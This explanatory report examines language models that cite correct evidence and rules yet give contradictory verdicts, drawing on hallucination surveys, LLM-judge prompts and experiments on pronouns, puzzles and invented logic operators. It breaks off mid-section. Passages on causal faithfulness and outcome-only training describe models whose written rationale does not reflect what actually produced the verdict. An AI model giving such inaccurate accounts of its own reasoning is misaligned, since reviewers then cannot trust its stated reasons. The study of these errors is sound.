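# When a language model cites the right evidence and the right rule but gives a contradictory verdict

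## What a contradictory verdict is

A contradictory verdict is a decision by a language model that cannot be true if the evidence and the rule it gives in the same response are both true. People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade essays, score other models' answers, and check documents against requirements. A full judgment has three parts. The evidence is what the model reports about the case, the rule is the criterion that determines which verdict follows from which evidence, and the verdict is the decision, such as pass or fail. The rationale is the text the model writes to support its verdict.

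Suppose a teacher's rule is that an essay passes if it cites at least two sources. A student cites three. The model's feedback repeats the rule, correctly lists the three sources by title, and ends with the verdict "fail". With *n* for the number of sources, the feedback amounts to this:

- Rule: if *n* ≥ 2, the essay passes.
- Evidence: *n* = 3.
- Verdict: the essay does not pass.

The essay has three sources and the rule requires at least two, so the essay must pass, but the verdict is a fail. Any two of these statements can be true together. An essay with three sources could fail if the rule required four, and an essay could fail the two-source rule if it had only one source. All three statements can't be true together, which is why each looks fine to someone who reads it alone. Logicians call such a set inconsistent, which LibreTexts' *Recognizing Inconsistency and Contradiction* defines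 as a set whose members cannot all be true.

The same textbook distinguishes contradictory statements, exactly one of which is true, from contrary statements, which cannot both be true but may both be false. "Pass" and "fail" are contradictory. If a rule yields 6 out of 10 and the model gives 4, the two scores are only contrary, since the right score might be 5. In this report, "contradictory verdict" covers both kinds.

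Consistency also depends on background assumptions, which in the essay case are that "fail" means "does not pass" and that the rule has no unstated exceptions. The rule's exact wording matters too. If the teacher had written that an essay passes *only if* it cites two sources, doing so would be necessary but not sufficient for passing, and the model could consistently fail the essay for another reason, such as its length.

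Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found real examples of contradictory verdicts in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer to each of twelve factual questions was correct, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is just under half. Another said that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, compared with none of the twelve for right answers. Because the prompts steered the model towards the wrong answer, three in twelve doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

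### Changing one element at a time

A correct response to the teacher's essay would report three sources, state the two-source rule and pass the student. The original error makes only the verdict wrong, whereas other errors affect other parts of the response.

| Case | What the essay cites | What the feedback contains | What failed | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory verdict | Three sources | Three sources, two required, fail | The verdict | The response alone |
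| Invented source | One source | Two sources, two required, pass | The evidence | The essay |
| Misquoted rule | Three sources | Three sources, four required, fail | The rule | The teacher's rule |
| Vague rule | Three sources | Three sources, "enough" required, fail | The rule, which settles nothing | The teacher's reading of "enough" |
| Right verdict, wrong reasons | Three sources | Two books the essay never mentions, two required, pass | The evidence | The essay |

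Without the essay or other outside material, a checker can detect only the contradictory verdict. Even then, the checker learns only that at least one of the three statements (the evidence, the rule or the verdict) is false. To establish that the verdict is the false one, the checker needs the essay and the teacher's rule. If the response doesn't state its rule, the checker also has to supply it.

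The invented source is a hallucination in the usual narrow sense, content that is false or that the source does not support. The feedback is coherent, and a reader who never opens the essay has no reason to doubt it. A misquoted rule is just as hard to spot from the response. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of models on a Polish legal examination, reports a similar error in law, where models drafting rulings tended to cite irrelevant or even non-existent provisions. The study's remedy was to restrict each justification to provisions and facts already extracted from the record.

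When a rule is vague, there may be no fact about whether a verdict contradicts it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that never named the decisive provision. One human examiner treated the omission as a flaw in the reasoning, while another regarded the provision as implicit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both placed the answer in the tier for correct answers with acceptable reasoning, but Gemini gave it 6 and GPT gave it 5.5. Neither score contradicts its rationale, because the tier's description does not determine which of the two scores is right. Partial credit in mathematics raises the same difficulty. In two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the model named the student's key error but still scored the answer higher than the expert did. Those scores are contradictory verdicts only if the marking scheme fixes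 how many marks to deduct for the error.

The right verdict with the wrong reasons is the easiest of these errors to miss, because scoring by verdict alone counts it as a success. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two models reviewed answers, some of which relied on a clause that a newer version of the document had replaced. The models caught 62% and 76% of these faulty answers when any objection counted, but only 33% and 24% when the objection also had to give the right reason, that the clause was no longer in force. The stricter figures are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35 of 50 replies, far below the study's 95% threshold.

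### Three meanings of "inconsistency"

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. At least three different faults are called inconsistency, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the essay case, the response contradicts itself. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this fault as a final answer that makes incompatible claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, without resolving the conflict. The paper separates it from a weaker fault, in which the evidence does not entail the conclusion, as when feedback lists one source and declares the essay well researched. Both belong to a wider class called reasoning-answer inconsistency, in which the written reasoning either contradicts the final answer or fails to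 support it. Wang and colleagues tested 25 models on 2,415 questions about images, with extended reasoning on and off, and found contradictions in 2.74% of responses on average. They chose the questions to provoke failures, so the figure does not describe everyday use. The figure is also noisy, since only about 54% of the contradictions their automatic labeller flagged on a separate human-labelled set were real.

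Inconsistency can also mean different answers to the same question. Researchers measure this by repeating or rewording a question, so they need at least two responses. If a model counts three sources on one run and passes the essay, then counts one on the next run and fails it, each response is coherent, but one is wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave six models the same requirements in affirmative and negative wording. The models changed their verdict between the two wordings in 14.1% of cases when the requirements were in Korean and 12.1% when they were in English. In one of these cases, the model reported the evidence correctly but inverted the rule, so its verdict was also contradictory. A contradictory verdict can also be consistent across runs. For example, a model might fail the three-source essay a hundred times out of a hundred, each time with the same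 rationale that contradicts the verdict.

The remaining fault is a mismatch between the written reasoning and the process that produced the answer. Suppose the model passed the essay because it was long, but the feedback reads "three sources, two required, pass". Every part of the feedback is true, but the count didn't affect the verdict. Causal faithfulness means that the written reasoning matches the actual process, and it is separate from source faithfulness, which is agreement with the text or instruction that the model received. To establish causal faithfulness, an experimenter has to change something, for instance by removing two sources while keeping the length the same, and see whether the verdict changes, because the response alone doesn't show what caused the verdict. A contradictory verdict may be a sign of a mismatch, but it isn't proof, since the model may have used its stated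 reasons and made a mistake at the last step.

The three are easy to confuse because of the vocabulary, especially the term "self-consistency". *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports it as a name for deductive reasoning without self-contradiction, in a discussion of answers to different questions. Novikova and colleagues use it in one passage for explanations that stay stable across similar inputs, and in another for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer.

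### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it takes all the text so far, assigns a probability P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₍<ᵢ₎) to each possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The verdict is one or a few of these tokens. After a rationale that counts three sources under a two-source rule, "pass" ought to be much more probable than "fail", but no step checks the verdict against the rule. In the Brazil response, the "yes" came first, so the population figures written after it cannot have influenced it.

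A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out, usually before its answer. Users can elicit one with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and developers now train models to produce one unprompted. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the steps it has written, so those steps can affect the answer. Causal faithfulness concerns whether they did so in a particular case.

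Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward *r*ᵢ for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, was

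*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 16 rewards. Nothing in the formula depends on what the reasoning says. If the correct answer is 15, an attempt whose reasoning arrives at 12 but whose final line reads 15 earns as much as one whose reasoning arrives at 15. DeepSeek-AI left the reasoning free on purpose, on the hypothesis that human-defined patterns might limit what the model could discover, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

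An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. AI judges are attractive because they are a cheap substitute for human raters, and Han and Kim cite earlier work in which strong models agreed with human preferences about as well as people agreed with each other. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full prompt of a widely used judge, the one for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The judge considers one criterion at a time and returns an "explanation" in words and a "criteria_met" field that is either true or false. A program then adds up the points for the criteria marked true and divides by the total of the positive points.

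Some HealthBench criteria describe faults and carry negative points, such as "fails to give the user accurate information". If the answer is accurate, the judge should return false. A judge that writes that the information was accurate but returns true has given a contradictory verdict, and the answer loses points for a fault the judge has just ruled out. Prompt designers evidently expect this error. The HealthBench prompt works through two examples of undesirable criteria, and the medical judging prompt in *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, includes the instruction "do not invert the verdict".

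### Why the error gets past readers and programs

A careful teacher who reviews AI feedback will probably check the quoted evidence first, because language models are known for inventing quotations. In the essay case, the teacher will find that the three sources are there and the rule is the right one. Both are good reasons to trust the verdict, even though it contradicts the evidence and the rule.

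Kim and colleagues measured how readers respond to such contradictions in an experiment with 308 participants. When a response gave a wrong answer, participants gave the same answer 83.3% of the time if the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time if it was inconsistent. The comparison is rough, because only three of the twelve questions had inconsistent explanations and the researchers did not assign them at random. The responses were also under 180 words and needed no expert knowledge, and the researchers add that a contradiction may have little or no effect where it is harder to notice, as in a long or technical response.

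A program that reads only the verdict cannot detect the contradiction. In the HealthBench scheme, only the true-or-false field enters the score. When a judge's output was malformed, Flathers and colleagues had their program search the text for the true-or-false value and keep it, regardless of the explanation. The mathematics version of the *APTER* prompt drops explanations, so a judge that misapplies a criterion leaves no written reasoning to compare with its verdict.

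## How surveys separate it from hallucination

Surveys of language-model errors disagree about whether a contradictory verdict is a hallucination. One of the most cited classifications includes it as "logical inconsistency", and several later surveys do the same. Other researchers want to reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's input or training data, or for confident wrong answers. The choice matters because people often try to reduce hallucination with fact-checking or retrieval (finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt), and neither helps much when the feedback already contains the right evidence and the right rule.

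### From stray translations to false facts

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the use of "hallucination" for generated text to 2019 work on machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. Other researchers applied the term to summaries, dialogue and question answering. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) brought this work together in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* and adopted what they considered the standard definition: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

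Ji and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article says that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese COVID-19 vaccine trials that the article never mentions. These additions can be true, and Ji and colleagues note that they are sometimes useful.

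In this scheme, whether the "fail" verdict on the three-source essay is an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination depends on what counts as the source. If the source includes both the essay and the teacher's rule, the verdict contradicts it and is intrinsic. If the source is only the essay, the verdict is extrinsic because nothing in the essay indicates whether three citations are enough.

Either way, hallucination is a conflict between the response and something outside it, whereas a contradictory verdict is a conflict within the response. A response can have either problem without the other. Suppose an essay cites only one source, and the feedback reports three, repeats the two-source rule and fails the student. The verdict contradicts the stated evidence and rule, but it is correct because the essay cites only one source. A checker using Ji and colleagues' categories would flag the count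 of three but not the "fail".

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey first circulated in 2023, sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. Input-conflicting output departs from the user's instructions or material. Fact-conflicting output contradicts established knowledge or makes claims that can't be verified against it. Context-conflicting output contradicts something the model wrote earlier. In the survey's example of this last type, an answer about the NBA commissioner starts by discussing Adam Silver and a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of a former commissioner.

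The essay feedback is context-conflicting, because the model wrote "three sources" and "two required" before it wrote "fail". If the teacher put the rule in the prompt, the verdict also conflicts with the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models contradict themselves when they lose track of a long text or conversation, or fail to identify the relevant part of it. Only the second explanation could apply to three lines of feedback.

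Zhang and colleagues, like most researchers at the time, focused on fact-conflicting hallucination, partly because there is no authoritative reference to check it against and partly because it does more harm in practical use. The term narrowed as a result. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for false statements and for fabricated ones that nobody could verify.

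Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) were an exception. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, they asked four models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to write encyclopedia-style descriptions. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and part of the sentence's content, and asked it to write the sentence again. A second model then judged whether the two sentences contradicted each other. In one case, the original sentence gave the researcher William T. Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955, and the new one gave the year as 1960.

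For ChatGPT, 17.7% of sentences led to a contradiction. The researchers elicited the second sentence separately, so the figure is closer to a measure of how often a model answers the same question differently. It does not measure how often sentences in the same text conflict.

Mündler and colleagues' reason for studying contradictions does apply to the essay. A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false without anyone having to look it up. This is valuable when looking it up fails, and 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned matters that the researchers could not settle from Wikipedia or web searches. Their repair was to delete the disputed detail, which in Freeman's case left a sentence saying that he was born in the United States. That repair is less useful for grading, because deleting a disputed verdict leaves the teacher without a grade.

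### Logical inconsistency as a type of hallucination

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed the classification that most directly covers contradictory verdicts. They distinguish factuality hallucination, which contradicts real-world facts or invents them, from faithfulness hallucination. The latter has three subtypes: instruction inconsistency, where the output departs from what the user asked for; context inconsistency, where it departs from the material supplied; and logical inconsistency, where it contradicts itself. Logical inconsistency includes conflict "between the steps and the final answer". Their example is an equation that a model solves step by step, ending with a value that doesn't follow from the steps. (The survey has an inconsistency of its own here, giving the value as *x* = 3 in a table and *x* = 4 in the text.)

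The essay feedback closely matches this description. Its steps are the count of three and the minimum of two, and its final answer contradicts them. The feedback may also be instruction inconsistency if the teacher included the rule in the prompt, because the model was then told to apply it.

Later surveys repeated the scheme. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists the same three subtypes, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer. This broad category doesn't fit well with the short definitions that often introduce it. Huang and colleagues' abstract describes hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines it as plausible but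 incorrect or fabricated content, then lists logical inconsistencies among its forms. "Fail" is nonfactual only if a grade is a fact about the essay. That is reasonable under a two-source rule but harder to maintain when the grade depends on taste.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the two main classes into 11 categories. One category under faithfulness, "contradiction within output content", covers contradictory statements and flawed reasoning, and the essay feedback belongs in it.

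Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell the categories apart. They had GPT-4o insert errors of each type into correct outputs, and trained detectors on about 90,000 examples. On 2,248 test cases, the main detector correctly judged whether the text contained a hallucination 89% of the time, and gave the right category 83% of the time. It tended to confuse contradictions within the output with contradictions of the input, understandably, because the two can overlap. Feedback that repeats a teacher's rule and then breaks it, for example, contradicts both the prompt and itself. The detector did much worse on factual errors, which it often passed as correct, mainly because it lacked background knowledge. Since GPT-4o planted the errors, the scores may not hold for contradictions that arise naturally.

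Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, took logical inconsistency out of faithfulness and made it a third class. They start from the set *F*(*q*) of acceptable responses to a question *q*, and call any response outside that set a hallucination. By that definition every wrong answer is a hallucination, including every wrong verdict. Their definition of logical inconsistency is more specific. It breaks the response into simple propositions, written *ε*, and requires two of them to contradict each other:

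∃ *ε*ᵢ, *ε*ⱼ : *ε*ᵢ ⊕ *ε*ⱼ,

where ⊕ means "contradicts". The facts of the matter and the user's instructions play no part in this condition, so a checker can apply it to the response alone.

Taken literally, however, the condition misses the essay feedback, because no two of its three statements contradict each other. Li and colleagues offer an alternative condition, in which a proposition contradicts what a longer segment of the response expresses. This covers the feedback if the segment contains both the evidence and the rule, and if what it "expresses" includes what they jointly imply, since three sources and a minimum of two imply a pass. A program that looks for such errors by comparing statements two at a time will accept the feedback unless it first works out which verdict the evidence and rule require.

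Li and colleagues also describe a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it through flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. This definition covers a model that passes the three-source essay because the essay is long. Their formula, however, checks only whether anything in the training data supports the statements. Training data contains nothing about a student's new essay, so even correct feedback on it would seem to count as a hallucination under the formula.

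### Attempts to narrow the definition

In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that Huang's and Zhang's classifications both confuse hallucination with factual error. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when someone asks, after the 2024 Paris Olympics, where the latest Summer Games were held. The answer is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

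This definition is narrower, but it still covers the teacher's case. When the essay and the rule are both in the prompt, "fail" conflicts with the input and counts as an intrinsic hallucination. But if the teacher asks only whether the essay is well sourced, and the model itself proposes a minimum of two sources, the verdict contradicts the model's own standard and nothing in the prompt. Bang and colleagues' two categories have no obvious place for this second case, even though the three lines of feedback are the same.

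Liu and colleagues take a different approach and try to cover all the earlier definitions with one. The evaluator first specifies a reference world *W*, which contains the facts and rules that count as true for the task, and a policy *P* for resolving conflicts between sources. A response *y* to an input *x* is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world:

∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) : *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

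Here *C*(*y*) is the set of claims that the user can see in the response, and *T*, which depends on *W* and *P*, labels each claim true, false or unknown. If the world contains the essay and the teacher's rule, "the essay fails" is false, so the feedback is a hallucination. If the world contains only the essay, the claim is unknown, which Liu and colleagues don't automatically treat as a hallucination.

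They also want to separate hallucination from errors a model can make even with an accurate picture of the world, such as errors in planning. The essay feedback looks like such an error, since it describes the case correctly and goes wrong only at the last step. Their formula still counts it as hallucination, because the verdict is a visible claim that is false.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that a hallucination is a confident wrong answer, so "I don't know" never counts. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

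Kim, Gal and colleagues then divide hallucinations with a rewording test. The researcher asks the same question in about ten ways, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge, and the error is a "semantic illusion", which a simple change to the prompt may fix. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", which probably needs outside knowledge or retraining. They tested 14 existing methods and found that those for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

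The essay feedback is a confident wrong answer, so it also meets this strict definition. If a rewording produces "pass", the error is a semantic illusion, and the description fits because the model has the relevant information and misapplies it. If the model fails the essay under every rewording, the error is a confabulation, and the recommended remedy fits less well. Retraining might help, but outside knowledge won't, because the model has already written that the essay has three sources and needs two. The test is better suited to factual questions, where an error that survives every rewording suggests a missing fact. In grading, the same pattern could come from a persistent fault in applying the rule.

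### The dispute over the word

These researchers write about hallucination in general, but their arguments also apply to marking essays. Those who favour a wide definition can point out that a student who reads "fail" has received a false statement in fluent, confident prose. Kim, Gal and colleagues consider confident errors the most dangerous because they give the reader no reason to check. A contradictory verdict does give the reader a reason to check, though it is easy to miss.

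The older idea that hallucinated text is unfaithful to its context also supports a wide definition. The evidence and the rule are already in the model's context when it writes the verdict, so a "fail" that contradicts them departs from that context as much as a summary that gets a date wrong.

The argument against calling this error hallucination is that the model made nothing up, since it reported both the sources and the rule accurately. A fact-checker who takes the claims one at a time will confirm the source count and the rule, but can't look up whether "fail" is correct. To catch the error, the checker has to apply the rule to the evidence, which means grading the essay again.

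Retrieval doesn't help either, because the missing step is an inference. It also adds risks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can guarantee that the reference texts are reliable, and that a model used to compare them with a response may itself hallucinate. A teacher who added retrieval to the grading system would take on both risks without fixing the contradiction.

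Kang and colleagues describe detectors that flag a response when a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Some of these measures depend on how much the answers vary when the model responds several times, so they could miss the error if a model fails the essay every time with the same contradictory rationale. Similarly, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that existing detectors for factual questions picked up whether a model's answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. In one of their medical examples, a model chose the same wrong antibiotic, tetracycline, however the researchers ordered the options. They also found that retrieval lowered the overall rate of hallucination but made some answers depend on how the question was worded.

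Because the remedies differ, a single hallucination rate is a poor guide to contradictory verdicts. If a company reports that retrieval halved its grading system's hallucinations, a school learns little about how often the system fails essays that meet the rule. The school could learn that from a separate rate for contradictory verdicts, whether the company defines "hallucination" broadly or narrowly. The difference in remedies doesn't settle which definition is right. Huang and colleagues' category already contains errors that need different treatment, and Bang and colleagues, who define the word more narrowly, recommend different measures for hallucination and for factual error.

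### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent with the source and call it an antonym of hallucination. In research on explaining models, the word usually means that an explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Yang and colleagues use the word in both fields. They look forward to "more faithful language generation" in their survey's chapter on hallucination, and their chapter on explainability has a section on evaluating faithfulness.

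If a model passes an essay because of its length, feedback that instead cites a correct count of the sources is faithful to the essay but not to the model's reason. Feedback can also give the model's real reason while being unfaithful to the essay. This happens if the essay cites one source, but the model miscounts, writes "two sources" and passes the student because of that count.

Huang and colleagues' classification is the most likely to confuse readers, because they place conflict between reasoning and answer under "faithfulness hallucination". Only an experiment could show whether the written reasoning influenced the answer. A reader who knows only the causal meaning of "faithfulness" may take a contradictory verdict as proof that it did not, though the classification doesn't imply this. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and take a high faithfulness score from comparing summaries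 with their sources as evidence that a model's explanations reveal how it reached its decisions.

Even researchers who use the source meaning disagree about what it covers. Ji et al. use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the source text. Li et al. define a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to follow the user's instructions, and treat self-contradiction separately. Huang et al. and Xu et al. include conflicts with instructions, conflicts with source material and self-contradiction. If the model proposed the two-source minimum, a contradictory "fail" verdict could count as a faithfulness error under Xu et al.'s definition but not under Li et al.'s.

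Faithfulness to a source also doesn't guarantee truth. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A similar conflict arises in grading when a rubric contains a mistake and the model marks by a corrected version. If the feedback states the corrected rule, the verdict can be consistent with its rationale and still not be the one the teacher asked for.

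### A test and a remedy for each error

Sorting these errors by what a checker has to compare is more practical than grouping them under the word "hallucination". *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contradictions of a source are often easier to detect than unsupported additions, because a program can sometimes find contradictions by comparing the output with the source, while checking additions often requires outside knowledge. The table extends that approach to the other errors and lists remedies for a teacher who uses AI feedback. Bang and colleagues suggest retrieval for gaps in factual knowledge and declining to answer when the model is unsure. Most of the other remedies follow from the test for each error.

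| Error | Test that identifies it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback misreports the essay | Compare each reported passage with the essay | Require exact quotations and have a program match them to the essay |
| The feedback adds an invented fact about the world | Look the claim up in outside references | Use retrieval, or allow the model to say it doesn't know |
| The feedback relies on an outdated fact | Compare the claim with a current reference | Supply current material in the prompt |
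| The feedback misquotes the rule | Compare the quoted rule with the teacher's wording | Insert the rule's exact text by program |
| The rule is too vague to settle the verdict | Have two people apply it separately to the same evidence | Rewrite the rule |
| The verdict contradicts the stated evidence and rule | Work out the verdict they require and compare it with the one given | Check the evidence and rule, then derive the verdict again |
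| The verdict changes between runs or wordings | Repeat and reword the request | Revise the prompt, or combine several verdicts |
| The written reasoning did not produce the verdict | Change the reasoning or the essay and see whether the verdict changes | Judge the verdict on independent evidence, not on the rationale |

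## Experiments in which the reasoning is right and the answer wrong

Researchers need tasks on which they can check the reasoning and the answer separately to find out how often a model reasons correctly but answers wrongly. They have used ambiguous pronouns, grid puzzles, chains of logical operations and simple games. Models sometimes combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer on all of these, but the rates are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. The cause is also uncertain, partly because the reasoning didn't always come before the answer.

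### Ambiguous pronouns

In an early study, *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023), Liu, Sanyal and colleagues asked three models whom a pronoun referred to. One sentence said a guard was a big fan of a writer because "he was the best at writing romantic novels". A model explained that the guard admired the writer's romantic novels, but answered that "he" was the guard.

Liu and colleagues sorted such responses into three types. If *r*ᵢ is 1 when step *i* of the reasoning is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *a* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the types are:

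- Right reasoning, wrong answer: every *r*ᵢ = 1, but *a* = 0.
- Wrong reasoning, right answer: at least one *r*ᵢ = 0, but *a* = 1.
- Contradictory reasoning: one step contradicts another.

The guard response has correct reasoning but a wrong answer. In an example of wrong reasoning with a right answer, a model correctly linked "his" to an attendant, giving as its only reason that the attendant was male. The example of contradictory reasoning involves a cleaner who got mad at a farmer because "she brought lots of dirt". The model first stated that the farmer brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

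The guard response is a contradictory verdict, but many of the responses that Liu and colleagues counted are not. They treated reasoning as right if it contained no false or illogical step, even when it left out the clue that settles the question. In one sentence, a carpenter had to hire an assistant because "he was a friend of a friend". The model cited only the hiring and answered "the carpenter". That reasoning fails to support the answer but doesn't contradict it. Wrong reasoning with a right answer isn't necessarily contradictory either, since a bad argument can still support the right answer.

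Liu and colleagues took 50 questions each from WinoBias and WinoGender, which test whether models rely on gender stereotypes, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense. They varied whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reasoning first, and whether it included six worked examples. The table shows the share of responses with any of the three faults, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Answer first, no examples | Answer first, with examples | Reasoning first, no examples | Reasoning first, with examples |
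|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 34% | 34% | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 5% | 30% | 6% |

Claude 3 Opus did best overall, but its 30% rate of faulty responses comes mostly from WinoBias, where 64% of its responses were faulty even though 90% of its answers were right. Five of its 50 answers there were wrong, so at least 27 of the 32 faulty responses had the right answer. Similarly, when GPT-3.5 answered first without examples on WinoGender, 86% of its answers were right but 60% of its responses were faulty.

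Liu and colleagues then labelled 2,126 responses from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to see which faults were most common. Right reasoning with a wrong answer was usually rarer than the reverse. On WinoBias questions that run against a stereotype, it accounted for 25% of GPT-3.5's faulty responses, compared with 72% for wrong reasoning with a right answer. On questions that fit a stereotype, it accounted for only about 5%. Most of the remaining faults were circular arguments, such as the claim that "she" must be the analyst because the analyst is the one who needed to make a deposit. (The paper prints identical breakdowns for the two models on WinoGrande, probably by mistake.)

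In two exceptions, right reasoning with a wrong answer was more common than wrong reasoning with a right answer. For Mistral 7B on questions that run against a stereotype, it made up 48% of the faulty responses, compared with 33% for the reverse. For GPT-3.5, when it wrote its reasoning first and had worked examples to follow, it occurred in 44 of 200 responses, compared with 30 for the reverse. This second setting is the closest to a grader that explains before it decides, so the general finding may not apply to grading.

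According to Liu and colleagues, models that reason correctly but answer wrongly usually settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. They describe a model that focuses on the first person mentioned in the sentence, answers with that person and never connects the pronoun to the second. However, the prompts for the 2,126 responses asked for the answer first, so the task itself required an early conclusion, and the written reasoning could not have influenced it.

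They also tested whether GPT-4 could find the faulty responses, measuring its success by the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Here *P* is the share of flagged responses that were faulty, and *R* is the share of faulty responses that GPT-4 flagged. On GPT-3.5's responses to the questions that run against a stereotype, GPT-4 scored 52.2% when it checked for each kind of bad reasoning separately, and 25.3% when it judged only whether the response was self-contradictory. Four computer science students, working on 150 samples from the same question set, averaged 66.7%. Two of the paper's authors supplied the labels and agreed closely with each other. The students' lower score suggests that the categories are hard to apply even with definitions and examples.

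Liu and colleagues also removed the conclusion from the reasoning, had a model answer the question again from what was left, and checked whether the answer changed. This method scored only 20.8% on GPT-3.5's responses but 58.4% on Mistral 7B's, where right reasoning with a wrong answer was more common. The difference makes sense because a second attempt will probably produce the writer if the reasoning points to the writer and the original answer was the guard, whereas circular reasoning will probably lead to the same answer as before.

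### Grid puzzles

ConceptARC is a collection of puzzles built around simple concepts such as top and bottom. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver applies the same transformation to a new grid. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), the solver must also state the rule, so researchers can compare the stated rule with the finished grid.

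In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study, one model attempted 160 ConceptARC puzzles three times each, and a second model scored its understanding of the concept from the reasoning alone. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the model gave either a right answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning. Because the figure combines both cases, it is only an upper limit on how often sound reasoning led to a wrong answer.

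Even that limit depends on the judge model, since its mistakes about the reasoning can create or hide a mismatch. A grid also has many cells, so a model can state the right rule and still get one cell wrong. That is a slip in carrying out the rule, which is different from giving an essay a failing grade after writing that it meets the requirement. The study also found 34% inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same puzzle, but this is variation between responses, not contradiction within one.

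### Logic problems with invented operators

A 2026 experiment on logic avoids both difficulties, because a program can check every step and the answer is a single word. The researchers invented logical operators with nonsense names and gave models the table that defines each one. The operator BLIF, for example, works like this:

| *A* | *B* | *A* BLIF *B* |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | False | True |
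| False | True | False |
| False | False | False |

A problem chains several operations together, and its depth is the number of operations. Suppose that *A* is True, *B* is False and *C* is False, and the question is the value of (*A* BLIF *B*) BLIF *C*. This problem has depth 2:

1. *A* BLIF *B* is True BLIF False, which the table gives as True.
2. The result BLIF *C* is again True BLIF False, which is True.

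The correct answer is True. If a response completes both steps correctly and then answers "False", its verdict contradicts its evidence (the values) and its rule (the table).

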